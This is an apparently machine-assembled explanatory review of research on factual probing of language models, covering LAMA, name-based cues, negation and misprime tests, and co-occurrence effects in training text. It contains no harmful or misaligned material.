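# Do Factual Probes of Language Models Measure Stored Knowledge or Word Associations? The Evidence from Out-of-Distribution Tests

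## What a factual probe measures

A factual probe tests whether a language model holds a fact, either by asking the model for it or by reading it from the model's internal activations. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words go where. That text contains many facts, and since 2019 researchers have tried to measure how many of them a model learns. They usually give the model sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ...", and count how often it supplies the right word.

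In their survey *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for counting the facts a model has learned. These facts help to explain how well the model does on other tasks, and a model that holds enough of them might replace a knowledge base, a structured database that people otherwise fill by hand or with a chain of specialised programs. Both reasons assume that the model answers "Florence" because it learned something about Dante. But "Dante" looks like an Italian name and Florence is a well-known Italian city, so a model could give that answer with no information about the poet. Researchers disagree about how much of a probe's score comes from facts and how much from cues like these.

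### How a model fills the gap

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model of the GPT type reads from left to right. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps, each one conditional on the words before it:

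p(w₁, ..., w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × ... × p(w_N | w₁, ..., w_N₋₁)

Given the prompt "Dante was born in", a language model assigns some probability to "Florence", some to "Rome", and some to "the". Training rewards the model for predicting the next word in the text, regardless of why that word was predictable.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a masked language model. Its developers hid randomly chosen tokens in English Wikipedia and a collection of books, 3.3 billion words in total, and trained the network to predict each hidden token from the words on both sides. To probe BERT, a researcher hides the answer in a factual sentence and reads the probabilities BERT assigns to tokens at that position. In "Dante was born in [MASK] in the year 1265", BERT can use the year to predict the hidden word, while a left-to-right model has only "Dante was born in". BERT-base has 110 million parameters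 (the numbers adjusted during training) and BERT-large has 340 million. Both are far smaller than current models, but much of the controlled work on factual probes used them.

### The LAMA benchmark

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), the benchmark on which most later work builds. LAMA treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). *Inside-Out* (2025), which proposes a formal definition of a model's knowledge, still uses triples, partly because they make it easier to control for answers that a model could guess.

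LAMA draws on four sources, of which T-REx matters most here. T-REx is a set of triples from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Petroni and colleagues took 41 relations from it and at most 1,000 facts for each relation, for 34,039 facts in all. They wrote one template by hand for each relation, a sentence with gaps for the subject and object. Filling in the subject turns the template into a prompt.

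The probe includes only facts whose object is a single token, because longer answers require extra settings that would make the measurement less clear. All models rank the same list of about 21,000 tokens, since ranking the right token first is harder with a longer list. When a question has several right answers, such as "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ...", the scoring removes the other known right answers before ranking the candidates.

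The main score is precision at 1, the share of prompts for which the model's most probable answer is correct. Petroni and colleagues compute it for each relation and then average over relations. They count a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the hidden object in a sentence that expresses the fact.

For comparison they scored a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the relation's commonest answer in the test data.

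| Relations in T-REx | Facts | BERT-large | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (capital of) | 937 | 74.5% | 1.8% |
| Many-to-one (place of birth) | 20,006 | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Many-to-many (shares a border with) | 13,096 | 24.3% | 22.0% |
| All 41 relations | 34,039 | 32.3% | 22.0% |

BERT-large scores far above the baseline on capitals but barely above it on many-to-many relations. The baseline shows that a system with no information about any subject can score 22 points. This doesn't mean that 22 of BERT-large's 32 points came from repeating common answers, since the baseline could count the test answers and BERT-large could not. Petroni and colleagues also found that BERT-large did better on objects that its training text mentions often, but not on subjects mentioned often. If the score mainly reflected what the model had learned about each subject, one would expect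 the subject's frequency to matter.

### The lower-bound claim

Petroni and colleagues argue that a LAMA score is a lower bound on how much factual knowledge a model holds, because each template is only one way of asking for a fact. For some relations, they found that another wording worked better. Newman, Choubey and Rajani (2021) report in *P-Adapters* that BERT-base completes "The capital of Canada is ..." with Ottawa but "Canada, which has the capital city ..." with Winnipeg. A wrong answer therefore does not show that the model lacks the fact. Petroni and colleagues compare this to a knowledge base that returns nothing when a user queries "is-working-for" because the database's label is "works-for".

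This seems right as far as it goes, but it covers errors in one direction only. Let H be the share of facts that a model holds, M the share that it holds but fails to produce under the template, and F the share that it does not hold but answers correctly anyway. Then

score = H − M + F

and the score is a lower bound on H only as long as F is no larger than M. The argument from wording gives good reason to think that M is above zero. It says nothing about F, and a LAMA score alone does not reveal either number. Later researchers tried to shrink M by searching for better prompts, though Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that the search can itself push F up.

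### Five routes to "Florence"

What could F consist of? For "Dante was born in ...", a model can reach the right answer in at least these ways:

- **A stored fact.** The training text stated or implied where Dante was born, and the model retained it as information about him.
- **The name.** "Dante" resembles the names of people born in Italy, and Florence is among the likelier Italian cities. A model that works this way will also place an Argentine with an Italian surname in Italy.
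- **The commonest answer.** If many of the people in a test set are Florentines, a model that says "Florence" every time will score well. Over a wider set of people the commonest birthplace would be somewhere else, so for Dante this route probably works only together with the name.
- **The prompt's wording.** Some phrases pull towards particular answers whoever the subject is. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "was born in" and "London" go together so often in the training text.
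- **Co-occurrence.** "Dante" and "Florence" appear near each other in countless sentences, about his exile and his politics as much as his birth. A model that had only this link would be inclined to complete "Dante died in ..." with Florence too. He died in Ravenna.

All five put the same word at the top of the list, and precision at 1 measures only whether that word is correct. The result can depend on a small difference in probability. In one of LAMA's own examples, "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ...", BERT-large gave almost equal probability to Rome and Florence, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. The composer came from Florence. Rome ranked slightly higher, so the benchmark counts a miss. If Florence had ranked slightly higher, the benchmark would have counted a known fact, even though the prediction looks like a guess among Italian cities.

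Petroni and colleagues write that although BERT-large does better than its rivals, "this does not mean it does so for the right reasons", and they name co-occurrence as a possible explanation. Their results on a smaller set of facts about people fit that explanation. BERT-large gave the right birthplace for 16.1% of 2,937 people and the right date of birth for 1.4% of 1,825. A person's name gives some hint of where they were born but almost none of when. This evidence is only suggestive, since dates may be harder to learn for other reasons.

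Saynova and colleagues estimated how common the problem is in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. Of 1,209 facts that the model completes correctly and that earlier researchers had treated as recalled, they judged that 510 probably rested on shortcuts such as the form of a name, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. These counts are estimates that use Wikipedia page views as a proxy for what the model had learned, and the two groups may overlap. The researchers also filled templates with invented names, about which no model can have learned anything. GPT-2 XL still produced thousands of answers that recurred among its top three for at least five rewordings of the question. A consistent answer across rewordings therefore does not show that the model has stored a fact, because the name stays the same in every rewording and could prompt the same answer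 each time.

### What counts as a stored fact

Researchers cannot look up Dante's birthplace in a network as they would in a database, so a workable definition of a stored fact has to rely on the model's behaviour. A stored fact is information about a particular subject that the model acquired in training and can use to answer questions. The answer should change when the subject or the relation changes, and stay the same when only the form of the question changes.

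Researchers disagree about how much a model must be able to do with a fact to count as knowing it. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that under LAMA's definition, completing one sentence about the fact correctly is enough. They contrast this with a much stricter standard from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, under which the model must also accept everything that follows from the fact and nothing that contradicts it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the strict standard the model does not know that they are. Fierro and colleagues also describe a looser version, which requires only that the model get most of the relevant consequences right, and Llama meets it. In their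 survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 54% of the philosophers and 31% of the computer scientists said that language models do not currently know anything.

An experiment in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) shows why the form of the question matters. The researchers invented facts about countries, cities and animals, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion, and trained existing models further on them. One version of the training text stated each fact outright in ten wordings. The other only implied it, by assigning colours to several cities and then giving the colour of the capital, so the right city appeared alongside the country no more often than the wrong ones did.

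LLaMA 3 8B answered plain questions about the new facts with 100% accuracy, whether it was trained on outright or indirect statements of them. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 58.2% after the outright statements and 98.8% after the indirect ones. On questions that required combining two facts ("Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?"), it scored 38.8% and 92.5%, respectively. A probe made only of plain questions would have given both models the same score. The facts were few and the models learned them in a short extra round of training, so these results are weak evidence of how much of a model's ordinary knowledge is of either kind.

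A language model learns everything by adjusting its parameters to predict words, so whatever it holds about Dante's birth is itself a learned association. This objection to contrasting knowledge with association looks correct as a point about mechanism. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained both versions of their model on the same next-word objective and changed only the text. But associations can still differ in how specific they are (whether Florence is tied to Dante's birth or merely to Italian names) and in how usable they are once the question changes, and experiments can measure both differences. These differences may also correspond to different parts of the network: when Zhang and colleagues reset parts of the trained networks to their earlier state, plain answers depended on the middle layers after training on outright statements and on the lowest third of the layers after training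 on indirect ones.

### Kinds of probe, and two meanings of "out of distribution"

LAMA uses plain prompts, which a researcher writes once and does not adjust. A researcher or a program chooses or optimises tuned prompts on example facts so that the model gets more of them right. Some tuned prompts consist of ordinary words and others of vectors that correspond to no word. A truth classifier uses the model's internal activations, instead of its answers, to classify statements as true or false.

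Testers mostly give current chat models short open questions with search tools switched off. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 such questions, and another model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers on it, at 68%.

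Researchers try to separate stored facts from surface cues by changing part of the test and checking whether the score drops. They call this testing out of distribution. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of such tests, defines the term by a difference between two sets of data and classifies experiments by which two sets differ. Factual probes involve two such cases, and the literature calls both "out of distribution".

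In one kind of out-of-distribution test, the test data differ from the examples used to tune the probe. Newman and colleagues tuned their probe on one set of templates and facts, then tested it on new templates, a different mix of answers and prompts with typing errors. In the other kind, the test data differ from the model's training text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) stress this distinction in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. A truth classifier trained on clean sentences may fail on distorted ones because of a fault in the classifier, so they train and test it on distorted sentences and take a poor result as evidence about the model.

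A sentence can be far from a probe's tuning examples but close to the model's training text, or the reverse. "Dante is originally from ..." differs from the examples used to tune a probe only on "was born in", but such sentences are common on the web. "Born in Florence, Dante was" could be among the tuning examples and still be rare in the training text. A plain prompt has no tuning examples, so only distance from the training text applies. That distance is hard to measure because few developers publish their training data. Haller and colleagues estimate it from how improbable a sentence is under the model. For OLMo, whose training text is public, they confirmed that the estimate tracks how often the sentence's word sequences occur in that text.

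## Names that give away the answer, and questions containing "not"

In November 2019, the year LAMA appeared, two papers from Munich disputed that BERT's LAMA scores measure factual knowledge. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, removed the questions whose answers a name gives away and scored BERT on the rest. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, kept the questions but inserted "not" or put a misleading word in front. BERT did much worse on the first test and badly on the second. The test with names is fairly good evidence that part of BERT's score came from guessing, though the headline figure needs some explanation. The test with "not" mostly measures how models handle "not".

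### How the two filters work

Poerner and colleagues compare BERT to a friend at a quiz who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but wrongly gives Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor. The friend is judging by how the names sound. BERT-base gave the same two answers, and also gave Albanian for Orane Demazis and Kurdish for Kad Merad, both French actors.

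The researchers built two filters and called the remaining questions LAMA-UHN, for "UnHelpfulNames". The string-match filter deletes a question if the correct answer appears in the subject's name, as Apple does in "Apple Watch" and Fiat in "Fiat Multipla". It removes 12% of all questions, but 81% of those about manufacturers.

The person name filter uses BERT-base's own associations to find less obvious cues. For Jean Marais, BERT-base completes the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: ..." and then the same sentence with "Marais". If French is among the top three answers to either, the filter removes the question about his native language. For birthplaces and nationalities, the sentence is about a city or a country instead. The filter covers seven relations about people, and it removes 58% of the questions about native language and 23% of those about birthplace in T-REx.

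With LAMA's hand-written prompts, BERT-base answers 31.1% of the T-REx questions correctly, but only 21.8% of those that survive both filters, as Zhong and colleagues report. Always giving the commonest answer scores 23.8% on the filtered set, slightly more than BERT-base. (Tuned prompts reach 38.4%, but they can pick up cues from the facts used to tune them, as a later section explains.)

### What the fall in the score measures

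A fall of nine points does not mean that nine points of the original score were guesses, because the deleted facts may have been easier for other reasons. A model can also have stored a fact that the name happens to suggest. For example, BERT's training text may well state that Jean Marais was French, but the filter deletes the fact regardless.

The published version of the paper offers a way to check whether the deleted questions were simply easier. In it, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2020), in *E-BERT*, replaced the subject's name with a vector that identifies the subject but contains none of its spelling. The vectors came from Wikipedia2Vec, a program that learns them from Wikipedia's text and the links between its pages. To make them usable by BERT, the researchers looked for a matrix W that brings Wikipedia2Vec's vector F(x) for each ordinary word x as close as possible to BERT's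 own vector E(x) for that word:

minimise Σ_x ‖W F(x) − E(x)‖²

They then applied W to the vectors for subjects such as Jean Marais and left the rest of BERT unchanged. If the deleted questions were just easier than the others, this system, which does not use the subjects' names, should also score lower without those questions.

| Relation | Questions before and after filtering | BERT-base with names | BERT-base with vectors instead of names |
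|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 982 → 191 | 85.6% → 31.4% | 41.6% → 42.9% |
| Named after | 645 → 160 | 61.6% → 5.0% | 8.8% → 10.0% |
| Native language | 977 → 415 | 72.2% → 45.8% | 85.8% → 81.9% |
| Place of birth (T-REx) | 944 → 728 | 21.1% → 9.8% | 26.4% → 20.3% |
| Member of | 225 → 225 | 67.1% → 67.1% | 61.8% → 61.8% |
| Average over all relations | | 29.2% → 20.2% | 29.1% → 28.2% |

The averages include LAMA's smaller set of facts about people, which is why BERT-base starts at 29.2% here. The name-free system lost less than one point on average, so easier questions cannot explain much of BERT's overall loss. But the results vary a lot by relation.

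Most of the loss comes from the string match filter, which alone lowers the average from 29.2% to 22.3%. "Manufacturer" and "named after" together account for more than a quarter of the total loss. Deleting questions like "Fiat Multipla is produced by ..." seems sensible, but it is no evidence that BERT guesses from Italian-sounding names.

The questions about native language are better evidence that BERT relied on names. After filtering, BERT lost 26 points on them and the name-free system lost only four. On birthplaces, the name-free system lost about half as much as BERT, so the remaining questions were probably harder. This may be because the filter tends to delete people born in Paris, Tokyo and other large cities, which are common answers.

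One weakness of this comparison is that the vectors contain information from Wikipedia's links that BERT wasn't trained on. Another is that the person name filter puts BERT-base at a particular disadvantage, because it removes the questions where that model's associations are right. On native language questions, BERT-large lost 20 points, while BERT-base lost 26.

The filters also miss some cues. They delete no "member of" questions, yet Zhong and colleagues answered 59.6% of them correctly with a simple classifier that uses only the words in the subject's name and no language model. It apparently learned that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. BERT-base's 67.1% on this relation could come largely from the same cue, so even the filtered score does not measure stored facts alone.

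### Names in newer models

Saynova and colleagues applied both filters, plus one for the prompt's wording, to newer models. In their test with invented names, they found 9,224 prompts where the name or the wording could explain a consistent answer from Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023. For the older GPT-2 XL, they found 8,352. These counts don't suggest that the problem shrank in the newer model, though they are totals rather than rates.

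The researchers caution that the filters can only show that a model might have used a cue. So they also corrupted the subject's name in the model's input, then restored the internal state at one position at a time to see which position brought the answer back. The middle layers at the end of the subject's name mattered most for facts that GPT-2 XL had probably memorised, but no single position was decisive for invented people.

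A small classifier trained on these measurements sorted cases into recalled facts, cue-based answers, guesses and ordinary text with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. Such a classifier could help establish how a model reached a particular answer. However, the recalled facts concern well-known subjects and the cue-based answers concern people who do not exist, so the classifier may partly be detecting how familiar the subject is.

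In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (January 2026), Liu, Xiong and Schütze found no systematic effect of names on recall. This does not necessarily contradict the findings above, because the study varied a different name. They tested nine open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on 1,742 facts in five languages, asking for each fact both directly and through a short scene. In one scene, someone finds a letter that the subject wrote to their family as a child, and the model has to say what language it is in.

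The researchers varied only the name of the person who finds the letter. They first used invented names absent from the large text collections they searched, then 50 common real names from each language. In English prompts, Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 79.3% and 80.0%, whether the finder's name was English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese. The subject's name stayed in every prompt. If Jean Marais wrote the letter, a model could still guess French from "Jean", so the researchers did not test the cue that Poerner and colleagues found.

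Asking through a scene generally lowered accuracy. Google's Gemma 3 12B fell from 92.6% to 80.4% on capitals in English. It missed 43 capitals that it had given correctly when asked directly, so whether it supplies these facts depends on the wording. Larger models mostly lost less accuracy, though not consistently for capitals.

### "Birds cannot fly"

Kassner and Schütze inserted a negation into LAMA's templates, so that "Birds can ..." became "Birds cannot ...". A correct answer to one version should be wrong for the other, but BERT-large ranked "fly" first for both. Its top answer stayed the same for 23% of one-to-one relations such as capitals, 45% of many-to-one relations and 54% of many-to-many relations. The top answer of ELMo 5.5B, an older model trained on 5.5 billion tokens of text, stayed the same for 89% of many-to-one relations.

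These figures somewhat overstate how often BERT contradicts itself, because they include questions that it got wrong the first time. If BERT wrongly says someone was born in Rome, then "was not born in Rome" is true. BERT-large answers only about a third of the many-to-one questions correctly, so many of the repeated answers may be correct for the negated questions.

Kassner and Schütze conclude that models answer LAMA's questions by something closer to "shallow pattern matching" than to recalling facts. One of their experiments suggests a narrower reading. They trained BERT-base from scratch on artificial sentences of the form "x is good" and "x is not bad", half of them negative. The model completed about 90% of the training sentences correctly but only about 20% of new ones. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly.

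So the model learned how "not" works from labelled examples, but not from filling gaps. A model that hasn't learned this would complete "Dante was not born in ..." with "Florence" even if it had stored his birthplace.

Newer models still have this weakness. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and counted only cases where the model had answered the ordinary question correctly. Depending on the model, the answer stayed the same in 37–71% of those cases. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 45% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 34% of the time. People rarely ask such questions except by mistake, so these errors may be less common in everyday use.

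These models have presumably stored the capital of Spain, and two further results suggest that the trouble lies with "not". First, the six open models were more likely to repeat an answer under "not" when they had given it more confidence. We would expect the opposite if the repeated answers were mostly weak guesses. Second, the researchers trained Gemma 3 12B to handle negation better. On PopQA, the share of answers that changed under "not" rose from 58.1% to 96.6%, while accuracy on ordinary questions, which reflects the facts the model can supply, barely moved, from 21.9% to 22.1%.

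Yoon and colleagues also traced how Gemma processes these questions. Negation weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer ("Madrid") and strengthens a favoured alternative of the same kind ("Paris"). If the weakening is too slight, "Madrid" remains the top answer. A strongly supported answer needs more weakening, so a model can score worse on a negated probe because it knows the fact well.

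### A misleading word before the question

In their second test, Kassner and Schütze took questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put one word in front of each, as in "Prussia? Munich is located in ...". They call this word a misprime. The table shows the share of these questions that BERT-large then answered incorrectly.

| Text placed before the question | One-to-one relations (661 facts) | Many-to-one relations (7,034 facts) | Birthplaces in the smaller set (386 facts) |
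|---|---|---|---|
| A random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 12.7% | 22.1% | 11.7% |
| The answer to another question about the same relation ("Somalia?") | 20.6% | 48.3% | 44.7% |
| A wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly ("Prussia?") | 30.1% | 59.9% | 99.5% |
| The same wrong answer, followed by 20 neutral sentences | 28.1% | 41.2% | 98.4% |

These results are more informative about factual knowledge than the negation results, because the same disturbance affects some relations far more than others. When tested with the most disruptive single word, BERT kept about 70% of its answers for one-to-one relations but almost none for birthplaces. This fits the other evidence that BERT's answers about birthplaces are often guesses among several plausible cities, which a small disturbance can change. Still, losing an answer does not show that the model never stored it.

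In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that four Llama models and GPT-2 XL raise the probability of any word that has appeared in the prompt. Even a random word such as "Promotion", placed before a question about the colour of mangoes, becomes a more likely answer. The probability of such words often rises 10 to 100 times, though from a very low level. The researchers linked the effect to 3–10% of the models' attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. When they switched those heads off, the models' output was close to what they produce without the distracting words, so the original answer was still available.

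A true statement can distract a model as well. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is ...". They measured how far the score z of the right answer exceeds that of the distracting one:

M = z_right − z_distracting

In 1,722 of 2,280 test cases (75.5%), the model favoured the right answer without the extra sentence, and adding the sentence lowered M by at least 0.5. In these cases M fell by an average of 3.86, which cuts the odds of "Beijing" over "Tokyo" by a factor of about 47. The model may still favour "Beijing" after such a fall, so 75.5% is not an error rate.

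Switching off 80 attention heads more than reversed the loss on average, which supports the view that a misprime suppresses an answer without erasing it. But the suppressed answer may itself be a guess. For example, if the same repair worked on BERT, it would restore "Albanian" for Orane Demazis.

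## Answers that follow word co-occurrence in the training text

A misleading word in the prompt can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one, and the training text may have a similar effect. If a wrong word appears near the subject far more often than the right one, a model that has mainly learned which words go together will give the wrong one. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, names Google as the owner of Bell Labs. The actual owner is Nokia, but 5,167 documents in GPT-J's training text mention Bell Labs and Google together, while only 1,744 mention Bell Labs and Nokia.

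The example comes from *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023), which compares models' answers with counts of how often words appear together in their training text. These counts predict the answers well, but they would also do so if the models had learned the facts properly. Studies that try to separate these two explanations suggest that co-occurrence does drive some answers, though how many depends heavily on the model and the relation.

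### Counting pairs in the training text

Kang and Choi put the T-REx questions from LAMA to GPT-J and to three smaller models called GPT-Neo, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. All four learned from the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text. For each name or word, Kang and Choi listed the documents that contain it, and then counted how many documents were on both the subject's list and the object's. From these counts they computed how likely a document about subject s is to mention object o:

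P(o | s) = N(s, o) / N(s)

This measure is crude because it counts two words as a pair even if they are pages apart, and it treats everyone called Tim Mitchell as the same person. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilae-Dotan et al., 2025) introduced a search for a particular person or thing instead of a string of letters. At least 97% of the passages it found were about the right person or thing, while the share for one alternative method fell to 27%.

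Kang and Choi tested a baseline that ignores the relation's meaning and picks the candidate that appears in the most documents with the subject. When the candidates were limited to objects that are correct for some question about the same relation (only cities for birthplaces, for example), the baseline answered about 60% of the questions correctly, and GPT-J did no better under the same restriction.

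All four models were also most accurate on facts whose object appears in a large share of the documents that mention the subject, and least accurate on facts whose subject and object rarely appear together. Larger models scored higher overall, but the gap between frequent and rare pairs remained. Kang and Choi found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although they had to use the Pile as a stand-in for OpenAI's unpublished training text.

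Further training did not remove the pattern either. Kang and Choi trained the models on 70% of the LAMA facts, and the models learned the facts that were rare in the Pile less well, even though the new training data included them all. Dropping the facts with the highest co-occurrence from this data helped GPT-J learn the remaining rare facts, but made little difference on facts it had not been trained on.

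### Why the correlation is weak evidence

Sentences that state a fact usually name its subject and object together, so the facts stated most often in the training text tend to be those whose subject and object co-occur most. A model that learned facts by reading such sentences would do best on the facts stated most often. We should therefore expect accuracy to correlate with co-occurrence whether the model stores facts or only word associations.

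In *LMEnt*, accuracy on PopQA was more closely correlated with the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer than with the number of people who viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. The passage count helps predict which questions a model will get right, but each of those passages may also have taught the model the fact, so the correlation doesn't show whether the model relies on word association or stored knowledge.

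Errors are more informative than correct answers because a stored fact can't explain why a model gives a frequent wrong word instead of a rarer right one. Kang and Choi found that in 38% of GPT-J's errors, the model's answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. The table groups the errors by how often the right answer appears with the subject.

| Share of the subject's documents that contain the right answer (average) | Share that contain GPT-J's wrong answer (average) | Errors in which the wrong answer is the more frequent |
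|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 72% | 38% | 15% |
| 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 31% | 56% |
| 9% | 29% | 70% |
| 5% | 30% | 78% |
| 2% | 26% | 85% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| All errors: 46% | 35% | 38% |

Much of the rise from 0% to 95% in the last column follows from how Kang and Choi grouped the errors, though they conclude from it that the bias does the most damage when the right answer is rare. No wrong answer can be more frequent than a right answer that appears in every document about the subject, and almost any plausible wrong answer is more frequent than a right answer that appears in 1% of them. The middle column is better evidence. In every row, GPT-J's wrong answers co-occur fairly often with the subject, but they do so slightly less often as the right answer gets rarer. The 38% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often a random wrong answer of the right type would co-occur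 with the subject more than the correct one does. In the other 62% of errors, GPT-J's answer did not co-occur with the subject more often than the correct one.

Some of the individual errors also have other explanations. GPT-J placed Tim Mitchell's birth in London instead of Detroit, but "London" is a likely continuation of "was born in" whoever the subject is. It gave Tokyo instead of Kyoto as the place where Yutaka Abe died, which is a reasonable guess from a Japanese name. It placed *La Promesse* in France instead of Belgium, but the film has a French title. Later papers often repeat Kang and Choi's hypothetical example of a model that gives Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two words co-occur so often.

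### Estimating a causal effect

To find out whether co-occurrence causes an answer, one could change the counts in the training text, train the model again and see whether its answer changes. This is expensive, so Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate the result from existing models. (A later section describes experiments that do retrain models, after deleting sentences in which subject and object co-occur.)

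They began with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. In their graph, the facts of the world determine which subjects and objects people mention together. The facts, these co-occurrences and the available phrasings determine which sentences people write. Those sentences make up the training text, which shapes the model. The phrasing also determines the prompt, and the model and the prompt together produce the answer.

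The graph shows what a fair comparison has to hold constant. If Z stands for those other factors, the effect of setting a cause X to a particular value is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

X is whether an object is the one that appears most often with the subject, and Y is whether the model gives that object as its answer. Z is the number of sentences counted, in five bands from "at most one sentence" to "more than 1,000". One compares cases only within the same band, then averages over all the bands. Elazar and colleagues counted sentences, not whole documents, in Wikipedia and the collection of books on which BERT was trained.

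The web browser Safari, for example, appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256, so the two pairs fall in the same frequency band. The researchers compare how often a model answers with the word that appears most often with the subject (Apple) and how often with the second most frequent (Google). They use ordinary prompts such as "Safari is a product of ..." and 194 templates that ask for the same type of answer but express a different relation, such as "Safari was sold to ...". A model that relies only on the link between Safari and Apple will answer "Apple" to both.

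They also used this method to estimate the effect of the exact sentence appearing in the training text, and the effect of the object being the one that appears most often with the prompt's phrasing. The table gives each effect in percentage points.

| Model | Exact sentence in the training text | Most frequent object for the phrasing | Most frequent object for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
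| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 retrained copies of BERT-base (average) | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.2 to 6.3 | 3.1 to 8.2 | 14.0 to 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained on BERT's text | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

ALBERT and RoBERTa are close relatives of BERT. A hypothetical system that always answers correctly would score 0.2 in the last column, and networks with random parameters score between −0.1 and 0.5, so the effects in trained models are well above both. Surprisingly, RoBERTa learned from the same text as BERT but depends much less on which word most often appears with the subject, and more on the phrasing. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the reason may be that BERT and ALBERT were also trained on a task about pairs of sentences, while RoBERTa was not.

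The averages hide large differences between relations. In the 25 copies of BERT-base, the effect of the word that appears most often with the subject was about 58 points for manufacturers and for "capital of", 51 for continents, 1.9 for places of birth, and close to zero for occupations. So when BERT completes "Dante was born in ...", the city most often mentioned with Dante probably has little influence, which fits the earlier evidence that BERT guesses birthplaces from names. But a small effect doesn't show that BERT knows the birthplaces, because it may have learned little about these people.

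These estimates assume that the graph includes every factor that affects both the counts and the answers, which Elazar and colleagues call a strong and untestable assumption. It seems doubtful for manufacturers, because the graph leaves out the subject's name. Every sentence about the Fiat Multipla mentions Fiat, and BERT can also copy "Fiat" from the prompt. The estimate would then count part of the effect of spelling as an effect of co-occurrence.

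The figure for continents may also be too high because several of the templates for other relations are negations, such as "... is not located in ...". BERT tends to repeat its answer after "not" even for facts it has stored, so estimates without the negated templates would be useful.

### Teaching the same facts through different texts

Zhang and colleagues did not need such assumptions because they controlled the training text themselves. They taught models invented facts, such as that Andoria's capital is Copperton. The models reasoned much better with facts they had learned indirectly, through the colours of several cities, than with facts the text had stated outright.

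Zhang and colleagues also looked at the probabilities behind the answers, using two ratios:

comparison = p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(another city | the same prompt)

negation = p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has only linked Andoria with Copperton should have a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio near one, because both prompts contain "Andoria". After LLaMA 3 8B was trained on outright statements, the logarithm of its comparison ratio was 13.6 and that of its negation ratio was 0.003, so it strongly preferred Copperton to other cities and "not" made practically no difference. After training on the indirect text, the logarithms were 2.1 and 3.4, so the model preferred Copperton less strongly, but "not" did make a difference.

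This complicates the view that negated probes only measure how well a model handles "not", because the same model handled it differently depending on how it had learned the fact. One possible explanation is that repeating the outright statements in ten wordings, until the model could hardly improve, taught it to produce "Copperton" after almost anything that resembled them. It is unclear how often ordinary training, with its far more varied text, has this effect.

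The larger LLaMA 3 70B did no better than the 8B model after training on outright statements. It correctly answered 36.2% of reversed questions, such as "Which city is famous for its lion?", compared with 52.5% for the 8B model. The 70B model answered 95.0% correctly when it was trained on indirect statements instead. The researchers used a lighter training method for the 70B model, so the two sizes are not strictly comparable.

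Indirect statements had a smaller advantage over outright ones when the facts were real. Zhang and colleagues trained the 8B model on facts recently added to Wikipedia and asked it questions that combine several of them. The model answered 27.4% correctly before this training, 61.3% after training on outright statements and 74.6% after training on indirect ones. This advantage was 13 points, compared with 54 points on similar questions about the invented facts.

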